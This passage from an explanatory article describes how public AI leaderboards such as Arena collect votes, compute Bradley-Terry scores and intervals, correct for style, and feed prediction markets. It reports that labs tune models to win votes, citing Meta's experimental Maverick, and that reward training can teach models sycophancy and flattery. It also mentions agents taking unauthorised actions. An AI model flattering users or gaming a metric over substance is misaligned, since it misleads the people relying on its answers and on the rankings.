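# Privately run public leaderboards and how they came to judge AI systems

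## What public AI leaderboards are and who runs them

A public AI leaderboard is a web page that ranks AI models by a score and is updated as new models come out. A model here is a trained program that takes a request, usually text but sometimes an image or a document, and generates an answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The organisations that develop models are called labs, and the company, nonprofit or university group that maintains a leaderboard is called its operator. Many leaderboards take their scores from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

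Private operators run the AI rankings that labs cite and buyers consult, though some governments also test models. The best-known ranking is Arena, which was originally called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. Visitors type in whatever they like, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points (Arena, 2026). Interpreting these points takes a little statistics, because they are not a count of correct answers or of anything else.

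### Answer keys and votes

Scoring models on fixed tasks is the older and simpler method. An operator gives a model a set of questions with known answers, for example 500 of them, uses a program to compare the model's answers with the key, and publishes the percentage correct. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and university subjects, works this way. For coding benchmarks, the operator instead runs the program the model wrote and checks whether it produces the right outputs.

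In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out Arena's methods, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) grant that tests with fixed questions and answer keys are cheap to run and that anyone can repeat them. But they object that because the questions stay the same, they can leak into the text on which labs train their models, and a model may then reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Many ordinary requests, such as one for a tactful resignation letter, also have no single correct answer to put in a key.

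Voting avoids both problems. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that strangers would never share a marking scheme, so they asked users only which of two answers was better. The questions are new because users bring their own. But the votes measure what people prefer, and people can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. That is reassuring for the kind of question people asked in Arena's first months, but it is weaker evidence about questions that voters cannot check.

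Some leaderboards combine the two methods. Weekly programming contests supply new questions with definite answers, while MT-Bench and AlpacaEval each use a fixed list of open-ended questions and have another AI model judge the answers instead of a person.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The user opens the site in battle mode and types a prompt. Chiang and colleagues deliberately left out a list of suggested questions to get a variety of prompts.

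Arena's software then picks two models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which is in effect the site's rulebook, requires at least one of them to be available to the public. The other may be an unreleased model under a code name. The rules also allow the software to pick new and leading models more often than the rest.

The two answers appear side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The user may ask a follow-up question or vote straight away. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of Arena's early votes, describes four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the user votes, which is the last step in Arena's *How It Works*. A vote cast with the names already on screen does not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the software draws a new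 pair after each vote, even if the user stays in the same chat.

Hiding the models' identities keeps people from voting for a brand. This fails if an answer reveals which model wrote it, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing words like "GPT" or "Anthropic". In September 2025 Arena also began discarding the votes of users whose voting looked statistically arbitrary, one of many changes listed in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

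Arena made a bigger change in March 2026, when it started turning a tenth of its direct chats, in which a user picks one model and talks to it, into battles. The resulting votes have counted since 12 May. These battles brought in longer and harder prompts, but also two biases that Arena says were new to it. Voters leaned towards the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena kept the votes and corrected for both biases in the calculation.

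### From votes to a score

The 427 models on the text ranking form 90,951 possible pairs. Many of those pairs have never been compared directly, because Arena retires old models from battles but keeps them in the table. A simple win percentage would therefore make a mediocre model that mostly faced weak opponents look better than a good one that faced strong opponents.

Chess federations have the same difficulty, and Arena's solution is a close relative of theirs. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a single number. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, then

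P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 100 points. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the votes between them. A lead of 20 points gives 53%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. On Arena in late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-place model by 7 points, which corresponds to 51%, and the fifteenth-place model by 34 points, which corresponds to 55%. A user comparing the first and fifteenth models would therefore have preferred the fifteenth about 45% of the time.

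A computer finds the scores by searching for the numbers that make the votes people cast most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 640 of 1,000 battles, the best fit puts A 100 points ahead. With more models, the scores also depend on indirect comparisons. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A scores 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of battles against C. A leaderboard can therefore rank a 2023 model and a 2026 model in the same table even if no one has compared them directly.

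The method's main assumption is that if model A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C. A single number per model can't represent a case where C beats A instead. It also can't show that A writes better code but worse poetry than B, although Arena's separate rankings by subject and type of task help with that.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with the constant e where the version above has 10, which makes each of their units equal to about 174 Arena points. Multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000 makes the numbers look like chess ratings, a step Arena itself calls "purely cosmetic."

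So a high score does not mean that users were satisfied. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tracked 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% as the same voters became harder to please. Yet the ranking held steady in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes.

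Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both ratings after every game, so each new vote changed the scores immediately. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points, where E is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K is a constant that the operator chooses. With K at 4, a favourite with a 64% chance would gain 1.4 points by winning and lose 2.6 by losing. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. The ratings also fluctuated a good deal, so Arena's team shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders to steady them.

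LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, stopped using Elo in December 2023. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that most models do not change after release, so the order of the battles carries no information, and that Arena has the full history on file. Since then, each recalculation has fitted every model's score afresh from all the votes, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. However, a lab can alter a model without notice if it runs the model on its own servers. When LMSYS separated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which it had previously grouped together, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152.

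The current calculation corrects for some pairs being shown more often than others, and for biases such as the one towards the left-hand answer. If the software shows one pair twice as often as another, each vote on that pair counts half as much, so a lab gains nothing just because its model appears more. To correct for position, the fit includes a term that estimates how many points being on the left is worth, which keeps that advantage out of the models' scores. Arena uses the same method, which it calls "style control", to discount the effect of an answer's style and formatting.

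### How sure a score is

Every Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and a different batch of voters would have produced a slightly different score. A 20-point lead means the better model should win 53% of the time, and it takes roughly 1,200 direct battles between the two models to distinguish that reliably from a coin toss. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, spread over many opponents.

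This is why each score comes with a confidence interval, printed as a plus-or-minus figure. LMArena's publicly released software computes 95% intervals. If Arena collected fresh votes and recalculated the interval many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

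In Arena's text ranking from mid-November 2026, the top two models were both from Google. The first had 1,526 ± 10 points on 4,273 votes, and the second had 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779 votes. The first score could plausibly be anywhere between 1,516 and 1,536 and the second between 1,517 and 1,527, so nobody could tell which model voters preferred.

In November 2025 Arena began to print a "rank spread" beside each rank to show this. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the mid-November 2026 ranking, the fourth-place model, from Anthropic, scored 1,507 ± 6. Its interval ended at 1,513, below both Google models' intervals, so it could be third at best. Its rank spread was 3 to 10.

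Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The leader's spread ran from 1 to 3, and the spreads of the next seven models all included third place, so by Arena's definition eight models shared the lead, which a headline naming one winner leaves out. The rule is generous, since 25 points separated the first model from the eighth and some of their intervals did not overlap.

The same caution applies to fixed tasks. A score of 90% on a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, if one treats the questions as a sample of all those the test might have asked. These margins cover only sampling error. If the people who vote on Arena have different tastes from the people who will use the model, more votes will narrow the margin but won't correct for that difference.

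### How Arena became a company

Arena opened in April 2023 as a side project of LMSYS, a collective of researchers and students centred on the University of California, Berkeley. LMArena later described its early team as "a handful of PhD students and undergrads working day and night". Many free chatbots adapted from Meta's LLaMA model were appearing, and there was no good way to tell which ones worked well. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May, covering nine models and about 4,700 votes from a single week. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, ranked first.

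Six of those nine models now fill the last six places on the text ranking, and Vicuna-13B is 393rd.

By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had collected around 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and the commercial labs' models had been added. It moved to its own web address that September. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. In April 2025 the team announced that it would form a company, and Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* quoted the team's promise that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". The site relaunched as LMArena in May. The company's three founders, Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, had all co-written the 2024 methods paper.

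On 28 January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena, saying it had outgrown the "LM", which stood for language model. By then it also ranked systems that generate images and video. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million users a month (Arena, 2026). That month it also began ranking AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. This ranking uses votes along with other signs, such as whether users download the files an agent made or have to correct it. In October Arena added an "Alignment Index", which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions by agents.

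### The other operators

Arena is a company that venture investors fund. Most other operators score fixed tasks, and they are a mixed group.

Artificial Analysis is a commercial analyst that runs benchmarks on models from many labs, combines the results into an index and lists price and speed alongside. The fifth version of its work prompted the researcher Nathan Lambert to review the whole field. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. Labs have a fairly clear, though expensive, way to raise a score, but it is difficult to know which score is worth raising.

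Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that studies trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical method resembles Arena's, but it uses models' results on benchmarks instead of comparisons between models, and it estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability. Scale AI sells labs human-written and human-labelled data for training models. In 2024 it opened a set of leaderboards called SEAL, with test questions that it keeps private.

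Hugging Face is a platform where labs post open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. From 2023 to March 2025, it ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of these models on the same set of tests. Its site still hosts leaderboards that other groups maintain, as well as the voting data that Arena releases.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM in 2022. HELM was distinctive in reporting several measures for each task, such as accuracy, robustness to small changes in wording, and bias, so that readers could see what a single score hides. MLCommons is an industry consortium of chipmakers, cloud companies and universities. Its best-known benchmark, MLPerf, measures how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. In 2024 the consortium added AILuminate, which grades models on their responses to hazardous requests. Members set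 MLPerf's rules in working groups, and many of them then compete under those rules.

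## What makes a leaderboard infrastructure

A private service counts as infrastructure if it passes three tests: other people base decisions on it, substitutes are few or costly, and its failure harms people who never chose to use it. A card payment network passes all three. Shops set up their tills around it, a shop that left would lose customers, and an outage strands drivers at petrol stations even if they have never thought about who runs the network. A restaurant guide passes only the first test. Chefs may change a menu to please its inspectors, but a diner who distrusts the guide can buy another, and if it closed, most people would eat just as well.

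The case for public oversight of leaderboards rests mostly on the second and third tests. If people can easily drop a bad ranking, and only its users suffer from its mistakes, competition can probably deal with it.

### Who builds on the rankings

AI labs are the clearest example of reliance on leaderboards. When Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it said the model topped LMArena "by a significant margin". Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the site. Labs also pay to have results ready on launch day. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' revenue, lists "launch-day benchmarking" in its profile *Design Arena* among the services that labs buy from Design Arena, a rival voting site.

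Researchers also build on rankings, so a mistake in a ranking would carry over into their conclusions. Stanford's AI Index report for 2025 used Arena scores to compare the best American and Chinese models, and put the American lead at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages mean less than they seem to, because Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero point. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) proposes a step-by-step method, based partly on leaderboards, for choosing a model, and uses medical leaderboards as its example.

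The evidence on buyers is thinner and mixed. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) includes interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, among them data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how they select language models. The interviewees found leaderboards unintuitive, and even the technical staff struggled to say what a score would mean for their own project. But they said raw scores would make them more inclined to choose the highest-scoring model, even if another would do the job about as well and fit the city's values better. So a ranking might influence buyers who can't interpret it. However, these interviews cover only one city, and the interviewees were predicting their own behaviour.

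### Bets that pay out on Arena

Some people bet directly on Arena's rankings. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. An exchange that wants to offer a bet on who has the best AI model needs a result both sides will accept, and the two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, have both used Arena's rankings.

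A February 2026 copy of *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's official terms for one of these contracts, bases the payout on "Rank (UB)" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a chosen date. UB stands for upper bound, the best rank that a model's confidence interval allows. Ties go to the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Kalshi ignores any later corrections by Arena. In Arena's mid-November 2026 ranking, Google's two leading models would have tied on this rank, and a 4-point gap in Arena score, well within the margin of error, would have decided the payout.

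Polymarket has changed its rules over time. For November 2025, the company with the highest Arena score won, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*. The rules for the end of 2026, in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, use a ranking with tie-breaks. The last tie-break is alphabetical order, so an exact tie between Google and xAI would go to Google.

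The 2025 rule also specified scores with style control off, meaning they aren't adjusted for an answer's length and formatting. Robinhood, a retail broker, offered its customers a contract that used the same setting, *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* Arena doesn't show this version of the ranking by default, so Robinhood had to tell customers to tick a box marked "Remove Style Control" to see it.

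The sums are real but modest. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of November* shows that traders had put $1.92 million into a Polymarket question on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026, and $3.27 million into one on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows a much smaller market, in which 378 people had traded $89,000. Kalshi's terms set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per model for each trader, the point at which an exchange may question a trader about a holding.

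One reason to take the bets seriously anyway is that insider trading is possible. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* bars trading by employees of the ranking's operator and anyone with important information that isn't public. Staff at a lab with an unreleased model on Arena can know about a strong new model before other traders do.

Exchanges use other leaderboards too. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August, describes nine Kalshi contracts on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark whose operator regularly rewrites the questions. If a company that Kalshi hasn't listed takes first place, all nine expire worthless.

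### What eight researchers told their interviewer

Experts might be expected to use rankings more carefully than gamblers do. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) studied this through interviews with eight computer scientists: five PhD students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. Three worked in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies and builds language models, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in an area left unnamed to protect the person's identity. Sadeghi recruited them through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and personal contacts, and interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes.

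Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight participants distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide, the paradox in the paper's title. Seven knew that labs can game leaderboards that use fixed questions, and five raised the risk of rigged votes on sites like Arena. One participant described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a first guess that narrows down which models to try. All eight preferred voting leaderboards to fixed tests. Some said this was because the prompts on voting sites come from real users, or because they had no idea what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant.

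The paradox looks less universal in the study's own tally. Five participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before they took part, and one said of model rankings, "I've never checked it". Only three of the eight described using a leaderboard as a filter. There are also six sceptics in the tally but eight in the text. Sadeghi showed everyone a visual guide to the two kinds of leaderboard, so some participants who preferred voting sites may have been reacting to an idea they had just learned about.

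These researchers mostly chose models that their peers recommended. Seven named such recommendations as their main method, and one estimated that they accounted for 90% of their own use. Leaderboards may still have had an influence, since a colleague may have found the recommended model on one, but the interviews couldn't establish this. Seven researchers also wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to use.

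The pressure was more direct in NLP. All three NLP researchers said that peer reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models. One participant said reviewers had asked why a study hadn't used a larger model, which a university budget couldn't cover. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

Eight interviews can show that an attitude exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is. Even if Sadeghi and colleagues had chosen the eight people at random, seven of eight would fit a true share anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. They warn against generalising and note that interviews capture what people say they do. They also write in their introduction that companies often rely on leaderboards to choose a model, but at least three of the four works they cite for this are about calculating rankings, not how companies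 buy.

### How hard a leaderboard is to replace

One argument against calling leaderboards infrastructure is that there are many of them. A buyer who distrusts Arena can consult Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's index or LiveBench. A careful buyer may not need any of them. One of the Waterloo participants described running every candidate model on a private set of test questions, and *From Values to Benchmarks* attempts to evaluate models for government work in Dutch. A large company can afford to run similar tests on its own documents and tasks. It has good reason to, because a general ranking doesn't measure which model is best at handling, for example, its insurance claims.

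People also drop leaderboards. Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard coding benchmark, had lost its value. Labs kept releasing and comparing models after both events.

If Arena goes offline, Polymarket's end-of-2026 market on who has the best model will stay open until the site comes back. If the site disappears for good, Polymarket will settle the bet using another source, which might give a different answer. The bet on reaching a particular Arena score has no such fallback and would resolve to "No".

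Yupp, a well-funded competitor, opened to the public in June 2025 and let people compare answers from more than 500 models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that feedback would earn users credits they could spend on AI models or cash out, and that Yupp was starting its own leaderboard, VIBE. In *Paid to use AI*, an edition of the start-up newsletter Failory, Nico writes that Yupp raised $33 million, signed up 1.3 million users and collected millions of preference signals a month. Several labs were already paying for access.

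Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026. In a statement reproduced by Infinity Compliance, its founder, Pankaj Gupta, said the company would return its remaining money to investors. Telecom Live's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* attributed the failure to weak product-market fit, meaning too few customers wanted the product, and reported that users had until 15 April to download their data.

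The reasons Nico gives have little to do with Arena, so they don't show that nobody can compete with it. AI companies were moving from chatbots to agents, labs increasingly wanted ratings from specialists instead of the general public, and users got tired of reading several answers to the same question. These changes should have hurt Arena too, but its monthly visitors doubled from 5 million to 10 million between January and June 2026, according to Sacra. Design Arena opened a month after Yupp with eight models and around 3,000 users. By August 2026 it had about 5.3 million users, and Sacra estimates that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $60 million in July.

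A newcomer can build a voting site and find customers for it, but becoming the ranking that everyone else quotes is harder. A lab that wants its launch noticed will cite the table that journalists already know, and an exchange will pick the one its traders already follow. Sadeghi and colleagues describe leaderboards as "coordination devices", and coordination seems to be the real obstacle for imitators like Yupp. Millions of votes don't help much if labs, reporters and traders are looking at a different table.

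Arena therefore passes the substitutes test as a shared reference point, but it hardly passes as a source of information about models. Most other leaderboards don't pass it at all. Yupp's closure fits this view, since people who had used its ranking could turn to Arena or Design Arena the same day. Arena could lose its position quickly if labs and journalists came to expect each other to stop quoting it.

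### The public, and people who never chose a ranking

Arena's reach among the general public is hard to judge from its own figures. *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos's thank-you note to users from around the end of June 2026, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and the 10 million monthly visitors whom Arena elsewhere calls "users". The text ranking was based on only 9.2 million votes in November, so the 82 million presumably includes votes for images, video and other categories, and perhaps votes that Arena discarded. Constantin counts just over 10 million evaluations in total, which is much closer to the number of votes in the text ranking alone.

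These numbers measure the use of a website more than the influence of its ranking. Arena has recorded between eight and nine conversations for every vote, which suggests that many visitors come for free access to good models and may never open the leaderboard. A survey asking a broad sample of people how they picked their chatbot would be better evidence. The Waterloo interviews covered how experts choose, but five of the eight computer scientists interviewed barely knew that leaderboards existed. If that is at all typical outside NLP, most of the public probably knows even less.

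A ranking can reach people who have never heard of it. 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, a Taiwanese news report, wrote that Google had a 70% chance of winning Polymarket's "best AI model" bet for October, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%. It presented the odds as the market's judgement of each company's strength in AI development. Polymarket has settled bets of this kind using Arena's table, but the article doesn't mention Arena, or that strangers voting on pairs of answers would decide the winner. OpenAI's low odds meant only that traders didn't expect it to top one table on a particular day, and its models could have been strong without doing so.

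Being misinformed by a news story is a mild harm, and there is little evidence of anything worse. Traders who lose money on Arena's ranking chose to bet on it, but others would be harmed mainly through someone else's decision. If an Amsterdam official picked the top-scoring model over one that suited the city better, residents would get worse service from a system they had no say in. If a lab tuned a model to win votes, the change would affect everyone who used it, including people who had never visited Arena. The NLP researcher whose reviewers wanted a larger model has already experienced a minor harm of this kind, but this is one person's account, and reviewers could make the same demand without a leaderboard.

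Errors in rankings would do more harm if buyers came to treat rankings as evidence of safety. An error in Arena's Alignment Index, for example, could lead a company to deploy an agent that deletes people's files without authorisation, and those people might not know that the company had consulted a ranking.

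## How rankings become training targets

A lab can train its model to place higher on a leaderboard, and the score then becomes a poorer guide to the model's ability. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies to Arena.

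### How a score rises while ability stands still

People vote for an answer partly because it is good and partly for other reasons, such as a friendly tone. As long as labs ignore tone, differences in score mostly reflect quality. Once labs train for the score, they tend to improve whatever raises it most easily.

Suppose two labs each have a model at 1,400 points. A week's work on accuracy adds 2 points to a model's score, and a week's work on tone and layout adds 10. If the first lab spends four weeks on accuracy and the second spends them on tone and layout, their models reach 1,408 and 1,440. The second model now wins about 55% of the votes between them, although only the first has become more accurate. Even if the changes to tone and layout had made the second model less accurate, lowering its score by 5 points, it would still lead by 27.

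A lab can train a model to flatter users without intending to. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a higher reward. If the reward is users' approval, the training can't distinguish approval of a correct answer from approval of a compliment. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames this kind of training for models' overconfidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). He recommends using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to defined fields such as legal work.

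The easiest way to score well on a fixed test is to learn its questions. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after its release. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls this the most visible case of problems that researchers had reported for years: test material in the training data, errors in the answer keys, and scores that reflected pattern matching more than capability.

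### The two Mavericks

The best-known case on Arena involves Meta, which released its open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement said that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Arena. That put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned for conversation. The leaderboard version's answers were expressive and full of emojis, and users soon noticed that the public version's were not, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta's announcement mentioned the difference, but the wording was easy to miss. The programmer Simon Willison first reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place, and later added a correction. In Interconnects'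 *Llama 4*, Nathan Lambert called the move "sneaky" and the results "fake".

Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. Meta told the technology site The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. But Heise notes that readers had no notice that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

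Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles for anyone to inspect and promised to rank the public version. It said Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

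By 12 April the public version was 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* described it as well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The thirty-place fall exaggerates the difference somewhat, since The Decoder noted that the score gaps between models were often marginal. The two ranks show that a lab could move a model a long way up the table by tuning it for voters, but not whether the experimental version was better or worse at mathematics or coding. Singh and colleagues later found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release.

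Arena also said it was updating its policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations", but its statement didn't include the new rule. According to Arena's current FAQ, a code-named model's score joins the public table only if the lab decides to release the model and the model meets Arena's policy. The score then appears under the model's official name. This should stop labs from advertising a score for a model nobody can get, but a lab can still tune a model for votes and then release it. Meta, for example, could have complied by releasing the experimental version.

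### What wins votes

The first features of style that Arena measured were the length of answers and their use of headers, bold text and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that all of these affected voters' choices to some extent, but length had a much larger effect than formatting.

Tone also matters to voters. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, defined as extremely enthusiastic and encouraging, beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests like "Roast me", where users want to be insulted.

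The answers compared may differ in quality as well as tone, so these figures don't prove that cheerfulness alone wins 64% of votes. A model can also flatter someone without being cheerful, by agreeing with a bad argument in a neutral tone, and Arena's five categories wouldn't capture that.

A more worrying problem is that voters may overlook factual errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When graders scored accuracy and other qualities separately, AI judges became noticeably better on factual accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. Some of the workers probably couldn't tell that the facts were wrong, which a better voting form won't fix.

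Leaderboards that use AI judges have a similar weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that the judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

Labs can train these biases into their models by accident. During training they often use a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices and then scores new answers. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that such models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that a significant bias can appear even when biased examples make up less than 1% of the data. A lab that trains its model to earn high scores from a preference model like this may end up with answers full of bullet points that nobody asked for.

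### How style control works

Style control, which Arena introduced in 2024, adds a term to the formula that turns scores into predicted votes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores, as before. S is the number of points that A's style is worth in that particular battle. If length were the only feature of style, S would be

S = c × (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

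where L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two answers and c is the value of length in points. Li and colleagues divide by the total length because a 20-word difference is obvious between answers of 20 and 40 words but trivial between answers of 500 and 520. The fraction is 0.33 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

The computer estimates c together with the models' scores. It can do this because the same models are compared many times with answers of different lengths, so it can measure from the votes how much more often a model wins when its answer is the longer one.

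Suppose the second lab in the example gained its 40 points only because its model writes 600 words where other models write 400. The fraction is then 200/1,000, or 0.2. If c is 200, S is 40 points, and the model's style-controlled score falls back to 1,400. The first lab's model, at 1,408, then rightly ranks above it.

On the real leaderboard, the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. When Arena later also corrected for emojis and tone, Meta's experimental Maverick fell in rank and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI adopted the same approach for its own voting leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is included because people may prefer an answer because it arrived sooner.

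But style control only corrects for features someone has thought to measure. A lab that can no longer gain from long answers can still gain from confident or flattering ones. The correction can also go too far. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps may be both longer and better. Style control could then count some of the explanation's benefit as an effect of length and score a thorough model too low.

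Li and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis was observational and hoped to follow it with randomised trials. Such a trial could separate the effect of length from that of quality by randomly showing voters longer or shorter versions of the same answer. Even a perfect estimate of style's effect wouldn't account for errors that voters don't notice, because those aren't a matter of style.

### Do gains on Arena carry over?

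Labs have said a little about how they treat scores. Meta said in 2025, in effect, that it had built a version for chat and wanted to see how it performed. That year, researchers at the lab Cohere, who led Singh and colleagues' study, wrote that other labs were probably using Arena data to gain an advantage. Cohere also has models on Arena, so this was an inference about its competitors.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether gains on Arena-style questions carry over to other tasks. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. If those comparisons had been Arena votes, the improvement from the first version to the third would have been worth about 200 points. Arena data did not raise their scores on MMLU,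 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, but the experiment has limits. An AI model, GPT-4o, picked the winners instead of human voters, and it may have rewarded style. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model explains things or how clearly it writes, so some of the improvement may have been real. The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style prompts without improving elsewhere, but not how much of any leading model's score came about this way.

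### When pleasing voters is the point

Arena reasonably replies that AI models are supposed to please their users. Its FAQ says that companies privately test many versions of a model before a release, and that Arena lets ordinary people influence which ones go forward. On this view, a lab that trains its model to win votes is responding to what its customers want.

Training a model to suit voters' preferences improves it when the voters resemble the model's users and can judge what matters in an answer. Someone who asks for a wedding toast knows whether it is charming. If voters prefer recipes with numbered steps, a lab improves its model by training it to number them.

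Voting works badly when the important part of an answer is hard to check, as with a drug dose or a legal citation, or when the benefit comes later. A student, for example, may vote for an answer that is pleasant to read but learn less from it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that voting leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not how well systems perform in long tasks with serious consequences. That seems too sweeping, given that Chiang and colleagues found the crowd mostly agreed with experts, but it is a fair warning to a hospital or a law firm.

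Meta's conduct is also hard to reconcile with the reply that the experimental Maverick was simply what users wanted. If it was, Meta had good reason to release it, but the company released a different version.

### Hardt's case for rankings

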